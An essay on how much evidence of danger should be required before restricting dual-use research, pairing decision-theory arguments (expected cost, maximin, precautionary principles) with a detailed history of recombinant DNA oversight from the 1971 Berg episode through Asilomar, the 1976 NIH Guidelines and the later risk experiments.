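# Evidence thresholds for restricting dual-use research: recombinant DNA, cryptography, gain-of-function virology and frontier AI

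## What an evidence threshold is

An evidence threshold is the kind and strength of evidence of danger that a decision-maker requires before restricting research. Governments, funders and sometimes scientists have to set one when research promises real benefits but might also do serious harm. A low threshold will stop some work that would have hurt nobody, while a high one may not be met until a disaster has happened.

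The problem arises mainly in dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Researchers at a US drug company described a clear example in 2022. They had spent years building AI models that predict whether a molecule will be toxic. For a talk at a security conference, they used the models to search for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones. In under six hours they had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. Sam Weiss Evans retold the episode in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and concluded that all research is dual use and that oversight built on lists of known threats will miss new ones. He may well be right about the lists, but calling all research dual use does little to help decide what to restrict, since nobody proposes to restrict all research.

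Officials have used narrower definitions. The 2012 US policy covered life-science research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something directly usable for serious harm, according to the summary in *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. This definition includes a fairly low evidence threshold, since a reasoned forecast is enough to meet it.

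### Accident and misuse

In the foreword to the World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), Soumya Swaminathan, then its chief scientist, distinguished accidents from inadvertent or deliberate misuse. The distinction matters because each involves different evidence and remedies.

An accident causes harm that nobody intends, as when a worker catches the virus under study or a filter fails. Its probability depends on how many laboratories do the work and how good their containment is (the physical barriers and deliberately weakened organisms that keep experimental material inside). Investigators can study this probability with infection records and equipment tests. The danger of an accident ends if the work stops and the laboratories destroy their stocks.

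Deliberate misuse begins when somebody sets out to do harm with a research result, such as a method, a genetic sequence or a piece of software. Its likelihood depends on who wants to do harm and what they could already do without the new result. There is little good data on how often it happens. The danger outlasts the project because nobody can recall a published method. One experiment can carry risks of both accident and misuse. A more transmissible influenza virus might leak from the lab, and a hostile group might copy its sequence from the journal, which better air filters would not prevent.

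### Seven questions in one

To decide how much evidence is enough to restrict dual-use research, a decision-maker has to answer seven questions rather than set a single quantity. There is no agreed method for answering them. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research.

A current example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved in July 2026. It deals mainly with "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous.

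| Question | Answer in the 2026 policy of the US Government |
|---|---|
| What harm do people fear? | Seven outcomes, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the return of an extinct agent, where serious consequences for society could follow |
| What has anyone observed or measured? | Nothing need have happened yet; investigators forecast what their experiment could produce |
| How strong must the evidence be? | For prohibition, an intention to produce such an outcome or a "substantial risk" of it; for review, the mere possibility |
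| Who bears the burden of proof? | Mostly the applicants, who attest in writing to the nature of their work and, in doubtful cases, supply a full risk-benefit assessment |
| Who judges? | The investigator, then the institution, then an independent body that advises the funding agency |
| What restriction follows? | No federal money for dangerous work; money for doubtful work only after review |
| What lifts it? | For a doubtful project, a recommendation that it falls outside the prohibited category. An earlier suspension of all such projects ends once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review |

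The policy in the table has two evidence thresholds, and the weaker evidence triggers a lighter response. The exit condition for the suspension (the finding or date that ends or loosens a restriction) is administrative, so the suspension can lapse without any new finding about the danger.

Decision-makers faced the same seven questions about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, cryptography from 1975 to 2000 and gain-of-function virology from 2001. They now face them about frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day.

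### The simplest decision rule

The plainest way to connect danger with restriction is to compare expected costs. Restrict when

**p × L × e > C**

Here p is the probability that the harm happens in a given year, L is the loss if it does, e is the share of the risk that the restriction would remove, and C is the restriction's annual cost. C must include the lost benefits of the research, such as getting a vaccine sooner. Dividing both sides by eL gives the threshold probability, C/(eL).

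Take a restriction that costs $2 billion a year, against a possible loss of $10 trillion, and assume that it would remove half the risk. The threshold is $2 billion divided by $5 trillion, which is 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500 a year. Anyone who believes the true probability is higher than that should restrict, under this rule, while also believing that the harm will probably not happen this century. (At 1 in 2,500 a year, the chance over a hundred years is about 4 percent.)

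People tend to forget e, the share of the risk that a restriction removes. The 2026 US policy forbids federal funding for the research it covers, but only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow it. If work moves to private funding or to another country, so that a restriction removes 5 percent of the risk instead of 50, the threshold in the example rises tenfold, to 1 in 250.

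The rule also treats a certain cost and a gamble with the same expected cost as equally bad, but most people do not. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) offers a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses only $19.80 on average, yet most people prefer the sure loss, which is why they buy insurance. A society with the same attitude to catastrophes would set its threshold somewhat below 1 in 2,500.

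### When nobody knows the probability

Under the rule above, the dispute becomes one about the value of p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have only rough probabilities or no meaningful ones. Under ignorance, they cannot even list the outcomes. Cost-benefit analysis, of which the rule is a simplified version, works well only under risk, and decisions about new research are rarely made under that condition.

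Two experts might put p at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. With the numbers above, the restriction is worth $50 billion a year by the first expert's estimate and $50 million by the second's, against the same cost of $2 billion. They would therefore reach opposite conclusions even though both applied the rule correctly. The dispute over laboratory-caused pandemics shows that gaps like this are plausible.

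A clean safety record is weak evidence that the yearly probability of a disaster is below the threshold of 1 in 2,500. If the probability were a constant 1 in 100, twenty-five times the threshold, the chance of fifty years without a disaster would still be about 60 percent. Ruling out a probability above the threshold with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 7,500 years without a disaster. So useful evidence has to come from the steps that lead to one: how often workers become infected, whether the organism survives outside the laboratory, and whether it then spreads.

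Another response is to do without probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to cases that meet four conditions: probabilities are unavailable or very shaky, the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. Dual-use research often fails the second condition because people care a great deal about the cures it could produce.

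### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who decides in this state of knowledge will sometimes be wrong. They may restrict harmless research, which is a false positive, or allow research that ends in catastrophe, which is a false negative. In the worked example, the false positive costs $2 billion a year for as long as the restriction lasts, and the false negative leads to a $10 trillion loss that a restriction might have prevented.

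Scientists normally guard against false positives by assuming that two things are unconnected until the data force them to conclude otherwise, because a false claim distorts later work. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that regulators should instead guard against false negatives, since a false belief that something is safe can kill people. This argument is strong for a food additive with a dozen substitutes, but weaker for research that itself protects people. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious-disease experts responded to the new US policy by warning that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

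One of the two errors is also easier to notice than the other. Everybody notices a catastrophe, but a needless restriction can last for decades because it may prevent the experiments that would have shown it to be needless.

The burden of proof matters partly because whoever carries it loses when the evidence is unclear, and so has a motive to make it clearer. Proponents who must show to a stated standard that their work is safe have a reason to investigate, but they may prefer not to investigate if the work is presumed safe until proven otherwise. The standard can be lower than certainty, which no proponent could supply.

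### What a pause can buy

A temporary pause can be worth its cost even when a lasting restriction is not. If the figures from the example stay the same, but experts see a 10 percent chance that p is 1 in 500 and a 90 percent chance that it is practically zero, the average p is 1 in 5,000, half the threshold. A lasting restriction would cost $2 billion a year and save an expected $1 billion, so it fails the test.

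A one-year pause, during which a study establishes which of the two values is right, loses $1 billion on balance. But there is a 10 percent chance that the study will find the higher value, in which case restriction saves an expected $10 billion a year at a cost of $2 billion, a net saving of $8 billion. A 10 percent chance of that saving is worth $800 million for each year after the pause, so the pause pays for itself before the end of the second year after it.

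This depends on the study being able to change the decision. If officials would let the work continue whatever the result, the information is worth nothing to them. It also depends on the study needing the pause. If researchers could do the study while the work continued, it would be better in this example to fund it and skip the pause. A pause can also prevent learning if only the paused experiments could supply the answer.

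According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall builds this into a general scheme in which a remedy of matching strength should follow when a threat is serious enough and the evidence for it passes some level. Randall requires less evidence for remedies that are more likely to produce new evidence. This is a good argument for pauses that come with a research plan, but it doesn't support a pause with no plan and no exit condition.

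### The precautionary principle

Much of the public argument about evidence and restriction uses the term "precautionary principle", which roughly means "better safe than sorry". The principle comes from environmental policy, and its versions differ enough that a reasonable person can accept one and reject another.

Governments endorsed a weak form of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not specify how much evidence short of certainty is enough, or who must produce it.

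The strong forms go further and place the burden of proof on those proposing an activity. Under the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a statement agreed at a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists, calls for precaution against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It states that the proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Read literally, the Charter's wording would stop most new research it covers, because researchers do experiments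 to study effects they do not fully understand.

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, though he calls it a truism. He objects to a strong form that requires regulation of any possible risk, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this form gives no direction because restriction creates risks too, so the principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating. For example, slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

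Defenders reply that this is a caricature. Randall points out that the paralysis follows only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle and the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and in cases such as asbestos the two risks were far from equal. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, adds a consistency test, under which no version of the principle may recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. He also denies that the weak form is trivial, because it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever numbers are missing.

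The reply rebuts the charge that every precautionary principle is incoherent. It helps less with virology, where both sides fear the same severe harm. Opponents of an experiment fear that it will start a pandemic, and supporters fear that without it the world will be unprepared for the next one. Both harms meet a severity requirement, so somebody still has to compare them.

Sunstein's more practical suggestion for the weak form is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A decision-maker then needs several evidence thresholds, and the lowest can be very low because meeting it only leads to a study.

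## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976: a pause without demonstrated harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s researchers made it by cutting DNA from two organisms with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut at particular points. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which let a fragment from one organism join a fragment from the other. One fragment had to be a vector, a piece of DNA that a cell will accept and copy. The usual vectors were plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). The researchers put the joined molecule into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign DNA along with its own each time it divided. By 1974 they had moved toad genes into *E. coli*.

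The method gave biologists a cheap way to get large amounts of a single gene. It also meant that a harmless bacterium from a species that lives in the human gut might acquire genes for a toxin, drug resistance or cancer and carry them out of the laboratory. No recombinant organism was known to have harmed anybody when scientists stopped some of the work in 1974, or when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976.

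### From a phone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the laboratory, called Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and told him to use a phage that could not grow in a gut bacterium.

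Accounts differ on whether Berg had meant to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he had not. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and worked from archives and interviews, writes that this was the step Berg postponed that autumn. Fredrickson's version seems more likely, because Mertz was interested in whether bacteria would reproduce SV40 DNA. The National Library of Medicine reports that Berg stopped because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe. He had placed the burden of proof on himself and set a standard that few experiments could meet.

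Berg then organised a meeting on laboratory hazards, which about 100 scientists attended in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They reviewed the evidence on whether viruses studied in laboratories cause cancer in people and found no cases. Some of the best evidence came from early polio vaccine that had been accidentally contaminated with SV40. Several million people had received it, with no visible change in the rate or type of cancer. The participants recognised that a fuller study was needed. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with SV40, later said that he and others had left less worried about laboratory viruses.

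Scientists disagreed about what risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the benefit of controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

The published proceedings of that meeting do not mention recombinant DNA, but within months it was the main worry. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had used a restriction enzyme to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and had put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, a small, informal research meeting. Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards.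 After about half an hour of discussion on the last morning, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In a letter that *Science* published in September, Singer and Söll warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses with unpredictable biological activity. A new capability had prompted the request, and there had been no accident or sick laboratory worker.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. The result was a letter with eleven signatories in *Science* that July, usually called the Berg letter. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

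- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to form toxins where those bacteria did not already have it, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself, since bacteria might then spread it through human populations and perhaps raise the incidence of cancer.

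They asked scientists to weigh carefully a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial vectors, but did not ask them to defer it. They also asked NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards and draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. The deferral would last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways of preventing the molecules from spreading. The second alternative proved important because, by the following February, they had made much more progress on containment than on evaluating the hazards.

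The moratorium had no legal force, yet everybody observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine. Compliance was not guaranteed. Lewis had earlier persuaded NIH to share his hybrid viruses only with laboratories that signed an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of the recipients failed to keep to it. The moratorium had the advantages of being public, short and signed by many of the best-known people in the field.

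Some scientists thought the wrong people had drafted the letter. The planning group at MIT included no plasmid specialists, although half of the restriction applied to plasmid research. Cohen threatened to write a rival letter, and Berg then invited him to sign the original. In London, Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, read a version in *Nature* in which a missing word made it appear to ban his long-standing research. He wrote to the journal, calling the statement pompous.

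### What anyone knew in February 1975

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They had no direct evidence of harm. Eighteen months later, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) still reported no known case in which the technique had created a hazardous agent. But researchers had done few such experiments, and hardly anyone had looked for harm, so the absence of known cases was weak evidence of safety.

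The indirect evidence was better, and some of it was reassuring. Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Stanford had cultured K-12 from a patient in the 1920s, and laboratories had grown it ever since. Singer (1977) later explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the strain does not usually establish itself in a healthy bowel. However, it does survive passage through the bowel, which gives it time to transfer a plasmid to a bacterium that can live there permanently.

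There was also a general evolutionary argument that a strain carrying useless foreign genes should grow more slowly than well-adapted natural bacteria and be outcompeted. NIH later quantified this in its impact statement. If an altered strain starts as 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural relatives, it will fall to one in a million in about 200 generations, or a little over eight days at one generation an hour. The argument does not apply to genes that help their host, as antibiotic resistance genes do wherever people take antibiotics, so it offers little reassurance about Type 1 experiments.

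Beyond this, the participants knew very little. The conference's report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), listed the gaps. Researchers had little information on how well laboratory bacteria and phages survive in the outside world, and even less on whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They knew nothing about whether bacteria or phages carrying genes from higher organisms could infect animals or plants. It was also unclear whether a bacterium could make the protein an animal gene codes for, and if it could not, many of the worst scenarios were impossible.

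Fredrickson points out that the experiments that might have settled such questions were often the restricted ones. Researchers could still learn some things during the pause without making recombinant DNA. Anderson and Smith, for example, fed ordinary E. coli K-12 to volunteers and counted the bacteria they excreted. More studies of that kind would have been useful, but molecular biologists did not usually study ecology or infections, and Berg and colleagues remarked that somebody would have to bring them together with the people who did.

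### Ignorance as a reason for caution

The organising committee wrote that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and that "it is this ignorance" that made considerable caution wise. It said that precautions should be strictest at the beginning, and that scientists should relax them as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed.

Taken by itself, the argument would apply to most new research, which involves similar ignorance. It also gives no way to decide which experiments to worry about or when to stop adding precautions. It was workable because the conference chose containment, which, unlike a ban, allows the work to go on. An organism that never leaves the laboratory cannot start an epidemic, whatever genes it carries. Under the simple decision rule, a low probability of harm was enough to justify containment, because containment could remove a large share of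 the risk with a moderate burden on research. Estimates of that probability could therefore differ enormously without changing the decision.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to persuade the conference to accept biological containment, the use of bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. People already knew of the idea, but Brenner led a session on it on the second afternoon, and a group of phage specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning. Berg and colleagues expected such organisms to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". Although still mostly a promise in February 1975, this progress satisfied the second half of the Berg letter's exit condition.

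The statement's central rule was that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. There were four levels.

| Level of risk | Experiments it covered | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign that they would be appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
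| Moderate | Some probability of an agent with significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that of the surroundings, and hosts and vectors with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside |
| High | Potentially severe disruption, with a serious hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested weak hosts and vectors |

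Since nobody could measure the risk, the committee assigned experiments to containment levels by proxy, mainly the ancestry of the organisms involved. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature counted as minimal risk, presumably because those combinations had already occurred. DNA from bacteria that do not swap genes required at least the low level. Random fragments of DNA from birds and mammals required the moderate level and weakened hosts, on the theory that warm-blooded animals, especially primates, were more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. These were reasonable guesses, and the committee described them as interim classifications that would need revising upward or downward.

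The committee thought that no available containment was good enough for three groups of experiments. Scientists were to defer cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make products potentially harmful to people, animals or plants. The 10-litre limit was easy to check, but someone still had to judge whether a product was potentially harmful.

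This was considerably looser than the Berg letter. Most work with animal viruses moved from the deferred list to the moderate level. Adding drug resistance to established human pathogens became permissible at the moderate or high level, depending on the organism's virulence.

### The dissents

Lewis pressed hardest for more caution. The conference's panel on animal viruses proposed to let most experiments restart under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk viruses. Every member signed except Lewis, who argued in a minority report that scientists should not recombine animal-virus DNA until they had also developed safer vectors. A day later the panel issued a unanimous amended report that endorsed both physical containment and safer vectors. Lewis got most of what he wanted in the conference's final statement, which required weakened hosts and vectors for most of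 this work, with an exception for purified and well-studied pieces of viral DNA.

Most of the open opposition came from people who thought the rules too strict. On the second day Watson, a signatory of the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the categorical restrictions that the plasmid panel had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. The question was fair because the evidence about hazards had hardly changed, but it applied equally to the moratorium's supporters, who had asked for time to evaluate the hazards and had produced little evaluation. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in bacterial genetics, worried instead that the recommendations would become legislation, which may be harder than a guideline to revise when the evidence changes.

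On the last morning Brenner asked for a show of hands on whether to end the pause and proceed with appropriate safeguards, and participants voted overwhelmingly in favour. After hours of amendments, they voted on the whole statement as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. About four people raised their hands against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg, and two other participants later said they had also voted no.

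The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of expert agreement than it looks. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had told the participants on the first day that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what a court might do to a scientist whose organism hurt somebody, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might get final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Anderson, perhaps the conference's harshest critic, voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

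### The 1976 Guidelines

An NIH advisory committee met immediately after the conference and adopted its recommendations as interim rules for research with NIH money. It then spent over a year on a detailed version. Most of the letters about the first full draft criticized it as too lax, while others criticized it as too strict. The committee then compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. The Guidelines acknowledge that, without firm data, the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known.

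NIH released the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, before completing the environmental review that US law normally required first, arguing that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape without rules. The list of prohibitions was longer than Asilomar's, adding certain cancer viruses, experiments likely to make plant diseases worse, any deliberate release of a recombinant organism, and the transfer of drug resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally, if this could compromise a useful drug. The committee could exempt work of direct benefit to society from the 10-litre limit. British guidelines of the same year, written with much the same evidence available, did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

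For everything else, the Guidelines set levels of both physical and biological containment. The physical levels, P1 to P4, roughly followed the four levels from Asilomar, from ordinary good practice at P1 to an isolated facility with air locks at P4. The biological levels applied to *E. coli* K-12. EK1 meant the standard strain with vectors that do not readily transfer themselves. EK2 meant a strain or vector that researchers had genetically weakened and tested in the laboratory, and EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The strictest combinations were for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cloned a mixture of fragments from an organism's entire DNA without knowing which genes the fragments contained.

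| Source of the DNA in a shotgun experiment | Containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

A researcher could earn a lower containment level by producing evidence. If DNA was at least 99 percent pure by weight and free of harmful genes, one of the two levels dropped by a step, so that bird DNA needed only P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1. Once a researcher had thoroughly characterised a clone and shown it to be free of harmful genes, it could move to P1 or P2 with the ordinary strain. This put the burden of proof on researchers, but the Guidelines specified fairly exactly what evidence they needed. The Guidelines bound only researchers who took the agency's money, a weakness that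 the 2026 US policy on gain-of-function research shares. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had applied them to their own grantees, but compliance was still voluntary for private companies.

### One survivor in 100 million

The most precise rule in the Guidelines was the test for EK2. As Singer described it, researchers would put a genetic marker on the vector and measure how often the marker survived outside specially designed laboratory conditions. The limit was 1 in 100 million. The National Library of Medicine describes the limit as the share of bacteria that survive, but tracking the marker is the better test because a dying bacterium can pass its plasmid to a healthy one.

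Singer took a typical laboratory accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. With 1,000 bacteria and a survival rate of 10⁻⁸, roughly one such accident in 100,000 would leave a survivor. But a dense culture of *E. coli* contains about a billion cells per millilitre, so 10 litres would hold about 10 trillion. If all of it went down the drain untreated, about 100,000 cells would survive at the same rate, so the limit on volume mattered even with weakened bacteria.

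The criterion was useful because two laboratories could run the test and compare results without settling whether recombinant bacteria were dangerous. Researchers who wanted to do EK2 work also knew what to build. The test was demanding, but by January 1977 NIH had certified the first systems: the strain χ1776 with either of two plasmids, and one modified phage. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so in practice anyone who wanted to clone random fragments of adult primate DNA needed one of the few P4 facilities.

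But the survival rate was only a proxy for risk. For a disaster to happen, a recombinant organism would have to be harmful, escape, survive, spread and then affect people. EK2 set a number for survival and left the other steps to judgment. It also relied on laboratory tests to predict what would happen in guts and sewers, which is presumably why the committee wanted animal tests for EK3. There is no sign that anyone derived 10⁻⁸ from an estimate of acceptable harm. It was a very small number that good genetics could achieve. That is a sensible way to choose a safety standard when nobody can calculate a better one, but it does not show that 10⁻⁷ would have been unsafe.

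### Who should decide

Berg had invited everyone who voted at Asilomar. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. The letter's nine signatories, from Harvard, MIT and Boston University, included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. They argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

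The signatories had a strong case on principle, because people who would gain from the research had a say in the decisions and those who would bear the risk did not. The lawyers on the programme praised the scientists' sense of responsibility but also told them that the public paid for the work and would insist on being heard. However, the signatories did not explain in their letter how wider participation would produce a better estimate of the hazard. Anderson had almost the opposite complaint, that the conference had too few experts of the right kind. When he asked the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. His complaint was easier to fix, since a dozen more specialists in infectious disease could have attended without changing the nature of the meeting.

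NIH partly met both. It held a public hearing in February 1976, with ethicists, lawyers and consumer representatives among the advisers. The committee that wrote the technical rules asked for and got a non-scientist member, a professor of government from Texas, but most of its members were still biologists, several of them active in the field.

The NIH Guidelines did not satisfy everybody in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. In July 1976, two weeks after their release, the city council called for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments in the city, later extended by another three. The council appointed a review board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additional safeguards, and the council wrote these recommendations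 into law. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators became law.

The outcome in Cambridge is evidence against the fear that laypeople would panic and ban the work. It is weaker evidence that they could have written the rules themselves, because the board started from the NIH Guidelines. Neither the board nor the NIH committee had good data on the hazards, because such data began to arrive only with the risk experiments of the following years.

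## Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982: the evidence that loosened the rules

Fredrickson, who issued the NIH Guidelines as director of NIH in June 1976, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revising within six months. They stayed practically frozen for another two years.

NIH had always meant to loosen the rules as evidence came in. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which records comments from the public hearing of February 1976, promised a review at least once a year. Containment would change only after "a substantiated change in the assessed risks". But NIH never specified what evidence would suffice or how it would revise the rules.

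At the hearing, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, proposed estimating three probabilities: that an organism escapes, that it survives outside, and that it then does harm. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wanted NIH to run the most worrying experiments itself, in its most secure laboratories, and adjust the rules to the results. NIH eventually did some of both. Evidence about survival came first because much of it already existed.

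### Falmouth and Ascot

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not readily turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Bernard Talbot's summary in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* is broader, and the difference became important later. He reports a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that recombinant DNA cannot convert it into a pathogen, without mentioning epidemics.

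The argument was that a bacterium can start an epidemic only if it can settle in the gut, cause disease, survive outside the body and infect the next person. K-12 usually failed to settle in the gut, even when people and calves swallowed 1 billion to 10 billion of the bacteria, hundreds of thousands of times more than in a typical laboratory accident. Bacteriologists had also tried to make K-12 dangerous by adding known disease genes, but had not produced a fully pathogenic strain.

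That left the possibility that K-12 would pass its foreign DNA to a hardier bacterium on its way through the gut. In calves on antibiotics, the kind of plasmid researchers used as a vector moved to other bacteria at a rate of no more than about 1 in 10 billion a day. This was reassuring, but people vary more than experimental calves. The drafters of the 1976 rules had taken the risk seriously enough to advise anyone on antibiotics to avoid the work until a week after treatment.

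The feeding and transfer figures were already in the 1976 draft. The main change at Falmouth was who interpreted them. Fredrickson concedes that, given another chance, the molecular biologists who wrote the rules would have consulted other disciplines, especially experts on infection, who had a better idea of how unlikely an epidemic strain of K-12 was.

The Falmouth meeting left open the question of cloning viral DNA. Even if K-12 itself was harmless, it might carry the DNA of a tumour virus into the body and release it there. Virologists met at Ascot, in England, in January 1978 to consider this risk. They concluded that viral DNA cloned in K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so, because a virus has a protein coat that gets its DNA into animal cells and a gut bacterium has nothing comparable. The reasoning was sound, but it only compared the risk from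 the cloned DNA with the risk from the virus, and nobody had yet published a direct test.

### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran that test and published it in *Science* in March 1979. They joined the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, to plasmids or phages and grew the recombinants in *E. coli*. They then fed the material to mice or injected it, and looked for polyoma infection.

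Polyoma was a good choice because it infects mice easily. Stoker (1960) reported in *Studies on the Oncogenic Activity of the Toronto Strain of Polyoma Virus* that it causes tumours in newborn mice, hamsters, rats and rabbits. *The In Vitro and In Vivo Analysis of Mammalian Tumour Viruses* describes tests in which injected mice passed the virus to litter mates, mothers and offspring in the same cage. The staff who handled it had no antibodies to it, which suggested that it did not infect people. The researchers could therefore set up something close to a worst case for the mice with little risk to themselves. They needed mice that were free of polyoma, because an existing infection would have looked like a positive result, and Stoker noted that the virus might be common in laboratory mice.

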